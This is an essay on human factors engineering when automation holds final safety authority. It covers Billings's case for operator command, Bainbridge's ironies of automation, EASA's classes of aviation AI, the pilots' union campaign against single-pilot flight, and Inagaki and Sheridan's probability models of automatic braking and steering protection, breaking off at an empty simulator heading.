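# Human factors engineering when automation, not the operator, holds final safety authority

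## What it means for automation to have the last word

Human factors engineering is the discipline of designing tasks, displays, procedures, staffing and training around what people can and cannot do, and testing the result. It developed around cockpits and control rooms in which a trained operator (the person assigned to run or watch the system) was responsible for safety and could overrule the machinery. Many systems still work that way, but in others automatic protection acts without the operator's consent or blocks the operator's command, and some reactor designs cool themselves after an accident without operator action. Engineers and regulators disagree about how far this should go. Some hold that the operator must stay in command, others would give authority to the operator or the automation, depending on which can act in time, and a third group would rather design the system so that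 its safety does not depend on an operator.

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were converging near Lake Constance, in southern Germany. One flight crew received an instruction from its collision avoidance system, which detects nearby traffic and issues commands to avoid it, and a different instruction from a human air traffic controller. The crew followed the controller, whose information was wrong, and the aircraft collided. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, attribute the accident to ambiguous procedures for the collision avoidance system combined with abnormal procedures on the ground.

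The controller's command took effect because the pilots carried it out. The collision avoidance system relied on the pilots to move the aircraft. A designer could have connected the same device to the flight controls, with or without a way for the pilots to cancel the manoeuvre. The danger and the calculation would have been the same, but final safety authority could have been different. Final safety authority is the power to decide what the system does when the operator and the automation disagree about a safety action.

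### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

People often run authority together with three other things, and arguments about automation go wrong when they do.

Ability is having the skill, time, information and tools to notice a problem, choose an adequate response and carry it out. Authority is permission to act, which the designer normally fixes in advance. Control is actually steering events, through a loop of perceiving, choosing and acting. Responsibility can mean a duty that somebody takes on before the event or a later judgement about who must answer for it. The term also needs a qualifier, because a person's assigned duties (role responsibility), actual influence on the outcome (causal responsibility) and liability in court (legal responsibility) may all differ.

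Authority includes permission to control a system and permission to change who controls it. A driver who switches on a lane-keeping system hands over some of the steering but keeps the right to take it back. Most disputes about the last word concern this right to take back control.

In a fair and workable design, people are responsible only for what they have the authority to decide, and they have authority only over what they are able to handle (responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability). Real systems often break this ordering, sometimes on purpose. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars around 2010, let the car take over in an emergency that unfolded too fast for human reactions, but the driver could still take control back. The designers knew that such a driver had the authority without the ability, and they accepted the mismatch because the law at the time required that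 a driver always be able to override.

Operators can also keep final authority but lose control without noticing. Feary and Roth describe a Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam in February 2009 with a failed radar altimeter, the instrument that measures height above the ground. The crew knew about the failure but did not realise that the faulty readings were also feeding the autothrottle. The autothrottle set less thrust than the approach needed, and the aircraft stalled. The cockpit indication was the same for the autothrottle behaviour the crew would have expected and the one that was happening. The pilots could have overridden the autothrottle at any moment by pushing the throttles forward, but they lacked the information they needed to use that authority.

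Responsibility is the easiest to separate from control, because a machine can exercise control but nobody can sue or discipline it. Blame has to fall on the people who built or deployed it, or on the operator. In the extreme case, the automation does everything and the operator still answers for all of it. Some researchers have tried to calculate the operator's actual share of causal responsibility in such systems.

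### Four arrangements

Designers can settle the question of final authority in four broad ways:

- The automation advises. A computer-based procedure system in a nuclear control room reads plant data, works through the logic of each step and recommends an action, which the operator may or may not take.
- The automation acts, and the operator can override it. Cruise control holds a car's speed until the driver brakes.
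- The automation acts, and the operator cannot override it. On Airbus airliners with computer-mediated controls, in normal operation, the computers cap the angle at which the wing meets the air, however hard the pilot pulls back.
- Safety needs no operator action. A reactor loses electrical power, and water circulating by natural convection carries off the remaining heat.

The line between "can" and "cannot" override is less sharp than it appears in the list. Soft protection resists the operator but yields to a deliberate effort, such as an unusually strong push on the controls. The operator cannot overcome hard protection while it is acting. If an override described in the manual takes longer to use than the emergency lasts, the operator cannot, in practice, override the automation.

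The natural-convection reactor is a different case because it may have no automation for the operator to disagree with. It relies on physical processes for safety, and its designer made the final safety decisions years earlier. A credited human action is an operator action that the safety analysis relies on to prevent or limit an accident. Under United States rules, a plant that meets its safety criteria without any such action is a self-reliant-mitigation facility. Operators may still be able to interfere with such a plant, so a designer has to determine separately whether safety requires an operator's action and whether an operator can defeat the safety features.

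One system can combine all four arrangements. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) develops review guidance for the automation in new nuclear plants, and its examples show this mixture. The procedure system that recommends an action can also run a preset sequence of steps itself and then stop for the operator. Operators can switch it back if they would rather control each transition. In the same plant, automatic equipment shuts the reactor down if conditions require it, and the designer can also add cooling by natural convection. So the question of who has the last word has a definite answer only for a particular function at a particular moment, not for the plant as a whole.

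O'Hara and colleagues state as a general principle that personnel should be in charge of the automation and able to redirect it, stop it and take over. They make an exception for critical actions that people cannot perform reliably in the time available, or have failed to perform, with automatic reactor shutdown as the example. The exception covers who may start a shutdown but not whether an operator may halt one that is under way, which is what distinguishes overridable from hard protection.

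### What levels of automation leave out

Engineers usually describe how people and machines divide work with a scale of levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in 1978 while studying remotely steered undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts by itself, and the levels differ only in the conditions under which it informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

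Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They separated four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. They pointed out that a designer can choose a different level of automation for each stage. A traffic display might gather and sort its data with no human help but leave every decision to the controller.

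Both schemes mainly measure how much of the work the machine does. They include authority in places, such as the veto at level 6, but don't measure it separately. An operator may be able to stop one level 7 system with a button but be unable to stop another. A system with less automation can even give the machine more authority. A pilot flying by hand under hard protection makes nearly every decision, so the flight ranks low on the scale, but the computers have the last word on the angle of the wing. A driverless train with an emergency stop that always works ranks near the top, but the person who pulls the handle has the last word.

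The nuclear guidance has a similar gap. O'Hara and colleagues use five levels of automation, adapted from a scheme by Charles Billings, who is best known for arguing that pilots must stay in command. The levels are manual operation, shared operation, operation by consent, operation by exception and autonomous operation, in which the operators monitor and step in as backup "if necessary, feasible, and permitted". Only the word "permitted" concerns final authority. O'Hara and colleagues also describe automation along six dimensions: its level, the functions it performs, its internal processes, its modes, the flexibility of the allocation and its reliability. Authority is not one of the six. The closest is flexibility, which covers who may change the allocation of work. In adaptable automation, the operator chooses who does what, while in adaptive automation, the system reassigns work when,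 say, a measure of the operator's workload crosses a threshold.

### The European aviation classes of AI

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorted AI applications by their relation to the "end user", such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. It based one of the boundaries between categories on authority.

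| Class | What the system does | What the end user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, 1B | Augments the person, or assists with choosing decisions and actions | Every decision and every action |
| 2A, 2B | Selects and carries out actions, in cooperation or collaboration with the person | Full oversight, and an override at any time |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | Remote monitoring, as a safeguard |
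| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions with full authority | No involvement |

In 2024, EASA described Level 3A as "safeguarded by the human" and Level 3B as making "non-supervised decisions". An interviewee in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, explained the distinction more simply, saying that humans can override decisions in 3A but not in 3B. This differs from EASA's wording, because a decision that nobody supervises has nobody present to override it, whereas a pilot facing hard protection is in the seat and tries to cancel an action but is blocked by the controls. Hard protection therefore has no obvious place in these classes. Conventional flight protection falls outside them anyway, since EASA was not targeting rule-based software that it had already certified.

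The classes tie authority to responsibility. At Level 2 the end user remains accountable for the operation, and EASA regarded accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. For Level 3, it said the transfer of authority would need separate consideration. EASA had not settled the question by September 2026. Its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors listed "who remains responsible" under advanced automation among the questions for authorities to raise with applicants (EASA, 2026).

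In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for consultation until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and describes operations in which the end user is remote or absent. An unofficial summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft allows for a remote person who intervenes when the system raises an alert, and also for "delegated oversight", in which an independent system replaces the human monitor. If the final text keeps delegated oversight, automation will take over part of the overseer's job as well.

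Formal rules are further behind. EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI, from November 2025, addresses only Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially accept no machine-learning components at the two most demanding design assurance levels, which cover functions whose failure would do the most harm. On those terms, a learning system in an airliner was still some way from holding final safety authority.

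### The steps of a human factors programme

All of this matters to human factors engineers because their working method assumes somebody with something to do. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the human factors work behind each plant design to check, as O'Hara and colleagues put it, that the design properly supports operators' performance and reliability. A conventional programme goes roughly in this order:

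| Step | What the team does | Does it presuppose an operator with a safety task? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating experience | Collects accidents, near misses and known difficulties from similar systems | No |
| Function allocation | Decides which functions go to people, to automation or to physical features of the design | No; this step decides whether such an operator will exist |
| Task analysis | Breaks each human function into steps and works out the time, information and skill they need | Yes for emergency tasks, no for maintenance and routine running |
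| Staffing | Sets the number of people and their qualifications | Largely, where emergencies determine the number |
| Interface | Designs displays, alarms and controls | Partly; alarms and override controls do |
| Procedures | Writes instructions for normal, abnormal and emergency operation | Yes for the emergency part |
| Training | Prepares people for those tasks and maintains their skills | Yes for the emergency part |
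| Validation | Puts crews through realistic scenarios and checks whether they succeed | Yes, in its usual form |

Nearly everything below the second row depends on the answer in that row. If function allocation leaves people with no safety task, much of the later work has nothing to apply to.

Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, argue that automation changes people's jobs more than it removes them, and often leaves tasks that look easy but need more training. They give several examples from shipping. Automation lets cargo ships and tankers run with crews of 8 to 12, where 30 to 40 were needed four decades earlier. Yet 75% of the items on the US Coast Guard's examination for radar operators tested skills that newer equipment had automated, and the examination under-represented the interpretive skills that the equipment made more important. After the cruise ship Royal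 Majesty lost its satellite position signal, its electronic chart kept showing it on course for more than 24 hours, until it ran aground.

These cases are persuasive for systems in which a person is still supposed to catch the machine's failures. They are less persuasive for a plant whose safety analysis does not rely on operators, since a crew there could miss a failure without causing an accident. The problem is most direct in validation, where a crew usually passes by bringing the simulated plant to a safe state. If the plant reaches that state unaided, a crew that does nothing will also pass. Testers would learn more by checking whether a crew's actions can make matters worse.

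## The view that the operator must stay in command

Charles Billings, a former flight surgeon who worked at NASA, gave this view its best-known form. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he conceded that airline accident rates had held steady or fallen as cockpits became more automated. But he worried about a new kind of accident, in which crews either relied on automation that had failed or misunderstood what the automation was doing. Crews at Detroit and Dallas, for example, apparently took off without checking that their aircraft were correctly configured, and the automatic warnings that should have caught the omission failed. Designers had installed such warnings as a backup, but the warnings had been reliable for years, and pilots had begun to treat them as the main safeguard.

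In his 1997 book, Billings traced the main problems to the automation's complexity, the coupling between its parts, its autonomy and its opacity. He proposed "human-centred" automation as the remedy and derived its requirements from a single starting point.

### Billings's argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The operator is responsible for the safety of the operation.
2. A person who is responsible for an outcome must have the authority to secure it.
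3. So the operator must be in command.
4. To command effectively, the operator must be involved, either by controlling the system directly or by managing the people and machines that control it.
5. To be involved, the operator needs a continuous flow of information about the state and progress of the operation.
6. The operator must also be able to monitor the automation, because automation fails, often in ways that nobody predicted.
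7. People recognise a failure by comparing what the automation does with what they expect it to do, so the automation must be predictable.

Billings added that the operator and the automation should monitor each other, since people fail too. Billings also required that each have information about the other's intentions, because without it a monitor cannot tell a mistake from a change of plan.

Step 2 is implicit in the 1991 report, which observes that United States regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to fulfil the responsibility. Billings was blunter in person, according to Sidney Dekker, his research assistant on the later book. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings's reaction to "Free Flight", a proposal to let aircraft choose their own routes. Its supporters accepted that controllers would miss some conflicts between aircraft and would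 have to rely on automation to find them. Billings objected that everyone would still hold the controller responsible for a collision. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* extends his framework to nuclear power.

On this view, operators need enough authority to carry out their duty, which may be less than an override for every function. Billings regarded automation as a tool, but he accepted that the tool might learn and work independently, and he thought designers had to automate tasks that were too urgent for people. Pilots of modern jets, for instance, cannot override the digital controller that meters fuel to an engine, but they can shut the engine down, so they still command the flight. This leaves open whether hard protection, such as a fixed limit on the angle of the wing, takes away too much authority.

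### Without the first premise

Billings presented step 1 as an assumption, taken from an airline industry plan that assumed people would keep managing the aviation system up to a stated year. He also said that a fully autonomous system is not human-centred "by definition", because people have no critical role in it once it is designed. His argument therefore applies only after someone has decided that there will be a responsible operator, and it cannot show that building a fully autonomous system would be a mistake.

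Step 2, that responsibility requires authority, also implies that an operator without authority should not be responsible. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the principle either by giving pilots an override or by accepting legal responsibility for what its automation decides. Fairness to the operator is a reason to give authority and responsibility to the same party, but it does not determine which party that should be.

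Some of the requirements survive without the premise because there are other reasons for them:

| Requirement | If the operator is no longer responsible for safety |
|---|---|
| The operator is in command | Falls, unless human command makes the system safer |
| The operator is involved | Falls along with command |
| The operator is informed | Stands for anyone who may have to step in, repair the system or restart it |
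| The operator can monitor the automation | Partly stands; the automation can still fail, but another machine might do the monitoring |
| The automation is predictable | Stands; testers, regulators and people nearby all need to know what it will do |
| The automation monitors the operator | Stands wherever an operator can still affect safety |
| Each knows the other's intentions | Stands wherever people and automation share a task |

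The cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave a reason for keeping operators informed that applies whoever is liable for the result. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argued that automation causes problems because it gives poor feedback, not because there is too much of it. Equipment that works well in normal conditions but gives people little feedback leaves them in difficulty when a situation exceeds the equipment's capabilities.

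The requirement that automation monitor the operator is harder to reconcile with the operator's command. Billings's main example of success was the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain. Such accidents fell sharply after airliners began carrying it in 1975. The device only warns, so the pilots remain in command. But once a machine can detect a pilot's error, a designer has an obvious reason to let it correct the error too.

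### Situations that nobody foresaw

A better defence of step 3 is that human command makes systems safer, whoever is responsible for them. Billings gave the example of a United Airlines DC-10 whose engine failed catastrophically in 1989. The crew lost all hydraulic power to the flight controls, steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines, and reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Most of those aboard survived. No designer had planned for that failure, and Billings doubted that any computer of the time could have coped with it. He said people can detect signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies with past experience.

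Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, approached the same problem from industrial process control. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that designers who try to eliminate unreliable operators make errors of their own, which can become a major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support. Her other ironies concern what automation does to the person who has to perform those tasks:

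- Manual skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may now control like a novice, and will usually have to take over when something is already wrong.
- Knowledge of the plant fades too. Bainbridge feared that the first automated plants were living off the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.
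- A person who has not been controlling the process lacks a current picture of it. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over in order to build one up. An emergency may not allow that.
- Operators have to check a computer that somebody installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They cannot follow its calculations in real time, and people are poor at watching for rare events.
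- Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.
- The most successful automation needs people least often, so it may need the greatest investment in their training.

Bainbridge's paper only partly supports the case for human operators, though it is often cited in their defence. The first two points, about designers, explain why a person may be needed, but the list explains why that person may not be able to help. She also accepted that failures unfolding within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and thought that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and failure would be unacceptable. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap.

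More than three decades later, Barry Strauch, who had worked at the United States National Transportation Safety Board, found the same problems in accident after accident. One case in his review, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, closely matches Bainbridge's warning about manual control. Two senior officers on a cruise ship entered the wrong sea state into its automatic navigation system. When alarms sounded, they raised the steering limit to silence them, then handed over to the second mate. The ship began turning too sharply. The mate had all the authority he needed to respond, but he did not know what settings the others had chosen. He switched to manual steering, as his training would suggest, and made the swings worse. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured.

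Strauch expects the ironies to persist. He argues that regulators and the public will demand a human operator until developers can credibly assure them that a system is free of anomalies, and that this operator will face the difficulties Bainbridge described. He adds that designers supply more functions than operators can master in the training available. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that pilots often taught themselves to use automation on ordinary flights. But Strauch notes that major airline accidents in the United States had become much rarer since 1983. Automation increased over that period while pilots stayed in command, so the trend does not show whether automation or pilot command reduced accidents.

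*The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a more confident case for people, treating the variability of human behaviour as an asset without which few of the usual human factors solutions would work. If operators routinely fill gaps that designers never noticed, an analysis that counts only operators' errors will underestimate their value. But operators do not always need final authority to fill those gaps. The case for letting them override the automation is strongest when the designer's assumptions have failed and the operator can recognise this in time to act.

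### Duty without power

Woods and colleagues (1994) argue in *Behind Human Error* that people who have responsibility but not authority are in a "responsibility-authority double bind". Their example is a nuclear plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where management required staff to follow every written procedure word for word. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Staff were at fault if they departed from a procedure and things went badly, or if they followed a procedure that turned out to be wrong. Waiting for formal permission slowed the work badly. Staff coped by building a covert system of work, which one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

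A computer that gives advice can create the same bind. Woods and colleagues consider an expert system, a program that diagnoses a fault by asking the operator questions and then recommends an action. The operator may formally be free to refuse, but the program controls how the problem gets solved. Operators are at fault if they reject good advice, accept bad advice, or rightly distrust the advice but then fail with their own solution. In experiments, this arrangement coped poorly with complications, partly because the person only supplied data and was badly placed to catch the program's mistakes.

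This gives step 2 a practical basis as well as a moral one, because separating authority from responsibility makes the whole system worse at handling surprises. Woods and colleagues call the evidence for this "limited but consistent", and the nuclear case concerns written rules, not automation. Their argument also has the same weakness as Billings's, because an employer can end the double bind by no longer blaming the operator. That would remove the unfairness, but somebody would still have to deal with the surprise.

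### What people on the spot know

A person at the scene may have information that no sensor supplies. *Behind Human Error* gives the example of a pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood. Its reading can be wrong if little blood is reaching the place where it is attached, so a reading of 80% could mean that the patient is in danger or that the measurement has failed. Unlike automation that acts on the reading alone, an anaesthetist can look at the patient and consider what the surgeon has just done.

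Strauch describes a more awkward industrial case, in which the people with final authority were hundreds of miles away and lacked the local information that proved decisive. In 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, spilling over 800,000 gallons. Alarms sounded almost immediately in a control centre in Edmonton, Canada, but the operators took them for a harmless break in the flow inside the pipe. They kept that diagnosis for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. They learned of the rupture when someone at the site told them.

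The argument therefore favours whichever side has the better information, which is not always the operator. Billings acknowledged that unaided pilots cannot sense much of what they need to know to fly. An instrument can measure the angle at which the wing meets the air far better than a pilot can feel it. But if the instrument fails, the pilot may be able to tell from other evidence that its reading makes no sense.

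### Does better automation leave less for people to control?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. A framework he published in 2020 replaces the single scale of automation levels with two axes, one for computer automation and one for human control, so a system can be high on both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture, sees a preview and can change the settings. Playing a piano involves high human control and little automation. An airbag is highly automated with little human control, because it has to inflate before anyone could decide whether it should.

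Shneiderman recommends aiming for high levels of both human control and automation in most systems. He accepts that some tasks need full computer control or full human control, but warns against too much of either. A camera can combine the two, but a photographer can usually take another picture, while a pilot close to the ground may get only one attempt. Like the older scales of automation, his human-control axis doesn't measure who has final authority. A pilot under hard protection would score high on it without having that authority.

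Mica Endsley, who studies how well operators understand what is going on around them, describes an "automation conundrum", which Strauch quotes. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. People who want operators to stay in command read this as a warning to designers to keep them involved. Endsley herself suggests that better displays and careful choices about the level of automation can improve the operator's response.

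Opponents can use the same claim to argue that an override loses its value as automation improves. Suppose that automation takes the wrong safety action once in every 100 cases, and that operators catch half of those errors but also cancel one correct action in every 10,000. In 100,000 cases, they catch 500 errors and cancel about 10 correct actions. Now suppose that the automation improves until it errs only once in 10,000 cases, and that its operators, out of practice, catch one error in ten. In 100,000 cases, they catch one error and still cancel about 10 correct actions. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism follows from the conundrum. Errors become rarer and operators become worse at catching them, while nothing makes operators less likely to interfere when the automation is right.

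Defenders of human command have two good replies. Mistaken overrides may do less harm than the automation errors that operators catch would have done, and training or better displays could make such overrides rarer. Whether either reply holds depends on evidence about the particular system. But defenders can't argue that operators must keep final authority simply because they would use it well, while automation steadily takes away the practice they need to do so.

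### What the pilots' unions say

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), which represents airline pilots in the United States and Canada, makes a version of this case in public. Its white paper on reduced crews describes automation as only a tool for flight crews, who "remain responsible for the safe outcome of every flight". That is Billings's first premise. The union's current campaign, however, is about how many pilots an airliner carries. Writing for ALPA in *RCO Update*, Francis (2025) demands that an airliner never fly with fewer than two pilots in the cockpit, both properly trained and rested. An Airbus with two such pilots would fully meet that demand, even though neither pilot could override its hard protection.

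The campaign, which ALPA runs with international and European pilots' associations, opposes a two-phase plan. As ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) describes it, one pilot would first fly alone during the cruise while the other rested elsewhere on the aircraft. Later, the airliner would have only one pilot, with occasional help from someone on the ground. In July 2025, ALPA (2025) publicised a letter in which senators from both parties asked the Federal Aviation Administration to oppose the first phase at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation. The plans have since been delayed, but ALPA regards this as a pause, according to AirlineGeeks' *ALPA Says Single-Pilot Efforts Not Finished* (2025). Francis reports in *ALPA Leads Fight Against Reduced-Crew Operations at ITF Congress* that the International Transport Workers' Federation also committed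 its resources to the campaign at a congress in Marrakech.

The pilots' union ALPA wants two pilots in every cockpit for redundancy. It argues that two pilots can share decisions under pressure, and that one can take over if the other falls ill. The union is open to the charge that it is protecting jobs, but it says the financial motive is on the other side and calls removing a pilot "slashing a safety net for a profit". Its *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (September 2025) cites a journal article on the risks of leaving one pilot alone during the cruise. In AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative*, the union's president cites a near-collision that a two-pilot crew averted.

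In the same article, Christian Scherer, an Airbus chief executive, says single-pilot flight is technologically feasible but effectively the same as flight with no pilot, because the aircraft has to cope if the only pilot is incapacitated. His remark helps the union's case, perhaps more than he intended. By his reasoning, an airline could not safely remove the second pilot until the automation could replace the first.

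The union's arguments may be right despite its interest in jobs, but its record is a reason to check them. Around 1980, ALPA wanted a third crew member on the new generation of jets. A presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two were enough, and ten years later Billings found no evidence that flying had become less safe. He credited crew-centred automation with making the smaller crew feasible, which suggests that a person can insist on human command without defending every job. ALPA's best answer is that going from two pilots to one is different from going from three crew members to two. After the third crew member left, each pilot still had another person to notice a mistake or take the controls, but a pilot flying alone would have only the automation.

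## The view that authority should go to whichever can act in time

Billings accepted that designers have to automate tasks that are too urgent for people. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, went further. He and Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-level scale of automation, argued that a machine should sometimes take authority from a person without the person's consent, even in a system built on human-centred principles.

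Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, begin with how a person in command can fail. A driver may overlook a hazard, misjudge it or fail to foresee what follows. Even a driver who understands the situation perfectly may have too little time to respond, and a machine that detects the delay but still waits for an order does not help. Billings reasoned that operators need authority because they are responsible. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that authority is useless to someone who cannot exercise it in time, and that it is unwise to blame such a person just because the designer gave them full authority.

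Proponents of this view admit that it breaks the rule that the human must have final authority, but they think the rule is too broad. In *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, Inagaki (2004) argued that the rule's supporters wrongly generalise from "the human should have final authority" to "the human should have it in every circumstance". He compared the rule to a constraint in an optimisation problem. Constraints can only shrink the set of possible solutions, so a designer who decides in advance that the person, or the computer, always has final authority may exclude the best design. The comparison is sound, but it doesn't show that the best design is among those excluded. It also leaves out a drawback of letting authority shift, which is that people have to know who holds it at any moment.

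Inagaki objects to the compromise of letting the person decide when to hand over to the automation, because it adds work at the worst time. Someone already overloaded would have to judge whether they were overloaded, which task to give up and when.

Drivers can have much less time to act than pilots. A ground proximity warning sounds 20 to 30 seconds before the predicted impact, but a driver may have only a few seconds to start avoiding an obstacle. In *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, Inagaki (2008) quotes Billings's claim that the user almost always knows more about the state of the world than the machine does. Inagaki thinks this depends on the user, because airline pilots train throughout their careers and most drivers never train again after getting a licence. These differences in time and training make machine authority easiest to justify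 in cars, the setting in which Inagaki and Sheridan argue for it.

### When the driver fails to act

They consider two kinds of mistake. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing. In the other, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer can respond to either mistake by warning the driver or by taking action itself.

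In the notation for the braking case, U means that the traffic situation is unsafe and S that it is safe. A means that the driver is acting, here by braking, and NA that the driver is not. The same letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's judgement, which may be wrong. For example, P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies a situation as unsafe when it is unsafe.

The computer first checks the traffic. If it classifies the situation as unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking, and it intervenes only if it detects no braking. A correct intervention therefore needs two correct judgements. If errors in the two are independent of each other, their probabilities multiply. A warning also needs the driver to respond, or "initiate action" (IA), which gives

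P(accident prevented by warning) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking doesn't need that response, so

P(accident prevented by action) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

The missing factor can't be greater than 1, so automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, regardless of the computer's accuracy. This assumes that the brakes work when the computer applies them and that braking then is enough to avoid the crash.

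The computer can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If the situation is safe and the driver, quite properly, isn't braking, then

P(false intervention) = P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

This probability is the same for a warning and for automatic braking, but the consequences differ. A false warning annoys the driver and may make the next one less credible. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. A less harmful error occurs when the computer fails to detect that the driver is already braking. The driver then gets a redundant warning or somewhat stronger braking than expected. Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare because cars can already measure the driver's braking.

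### How much a false braking may cost

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer recognises 95% of unsafe situations and 99% of cases in which the driver is not braking, and that 80% of drivers respond to a warning in time. A warning then prevents an accident with probability 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.752, while automatic braking prevents it with probability 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941.

Unsafe situations are rare, however. Suppose that 100 encounters are unsafe and 99,900 are safe, that the driver takes no action in any of them, and that the computer mistakes 1% of the safe ones for unsafe. Automatic braking prevents about 94 accidents and warnings prevent about 75, a difference of about 19. But the automatic system also brakes wrongly 99,900 × 0.01 × 0.99 times, or about 989. If false warnings do no harm, automatic braking is better only if the average false braking does less than 19/989,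 or about 2%, of the harm of an accident. If one false braking in 50 caused a rear-end collision as bad as the accidents prevented, the advantage would disappear.

The same comparison can be written for any values. Automatic braking wins if the cost of a false braking, as a fraction of the cost of an accident, is below

[P(U)/P(S)] × [P("U"|U)/P("U"|S)] × [1 − P(IA|warning)]

The first bracket is the ratio of unsafe to safe encounters, the next measures how well the computer tells them apart, and the last is the share of drivers who don't respond to a warning in time. P("NA"|NA) cancels out because it affects the benefit and the cost equally. If 95% of drivers responded to warnings in time instead of 80%, the limit would fall from about 2% to about 0.5%. If the computer mistook only 0.1% of safe situations for unsafe, the limit would rise to about 19%. If false warnings do have a cost, the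 limit applies to the extra cost of a false braking over a false warning.

So the prevention formulas alone can't settle who should have authority, even though automatic action always does better on them. The answer depends heavily on false detections, which Inagaki and Sheridan point out a computer can reduce by waiting to collect more information. Automatic braking can wait longer than a warning system, which must leave the driver time to hear the warning, understand it and react. The example above gives both systems the same rate of false detection, which probably understates the case for automatic braking.

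### When the driver does something dangerous

The lane-change case reverses the order of the checks. The computer first looks for signs that the driver is about to change lanes and then checks whether the next lane is clear. A now stands for the lane change, and U means that it would be unsafe.

If the computer acts against the lane change, hard protection might lock the steering or cancel whatever the driver does with the wheel, while soft protection makes the wheel stiffer. With BO for "breaks off the manoeuvre", the formulas are

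P(accident prevented by hard protection) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

P(accident prevented by soft protection) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

The formula for a warning is the same as for soft protection, except that the last factor is P(BO|warning). Soft protection therefore improves on a warning only if drivers take more notice of a stiff wheel than of a sound.

When the lane change is safe, hard protection, soft protection and warnings all have the same probability of intervening wrongly, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). Hard protection then stops the driver from changing lanes, soft protection makes the driver push harder, and a warning only annoys the driver. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can make P("U"|S) very small. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed detections, and no single threshold will suit drivers of different skill.

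Detecting what the driver intends is also harder than detecting whether the driver is braking. The computer has to infer the lane change before it happens, for example from glances at the side mirror. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* reviews simulator data in which truck drivers began checking the mirror much more often about 10 seconds before changing lanes. Some glances won't signal a lane change, so a warning system will warn drivers about manoeuvres they never planned. Protection that silently resists steering has an advantage here, because a driver who isn't turning the wheel won't feel the resistance.

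The formulas treat a wrongly blocked lane change as an inconvenience, which is often but not always true. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, a Japanese-language article on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, says that hard protection works if the machine's judgement can never be wrong. He imagines a tanker full of petrol braking suddenly ahead, too close for the driver to stop. A driver might reasonably prefer the risk of a collision in the next lane to hitting the tanker. Blocking the driver could therefore be a mistake even if the computer is right that the next lane is unsafe. To avoid that mistake, the computer would have to compare the danger of changing lanes with the danger of staying put, which better rear-facing sensors alone would not let it do.

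Soft protection lets the driver escape in that situation, but it also lets a driver who has misunderstood what is happening cancel a correct intervention. Inagaki accepts that this is a weakness. He sees no serious objection to a machine acting when a person can't, but considers it controversial to give a machine the authority to stop people from doing what they want.

### How drivers reacted in a simulator

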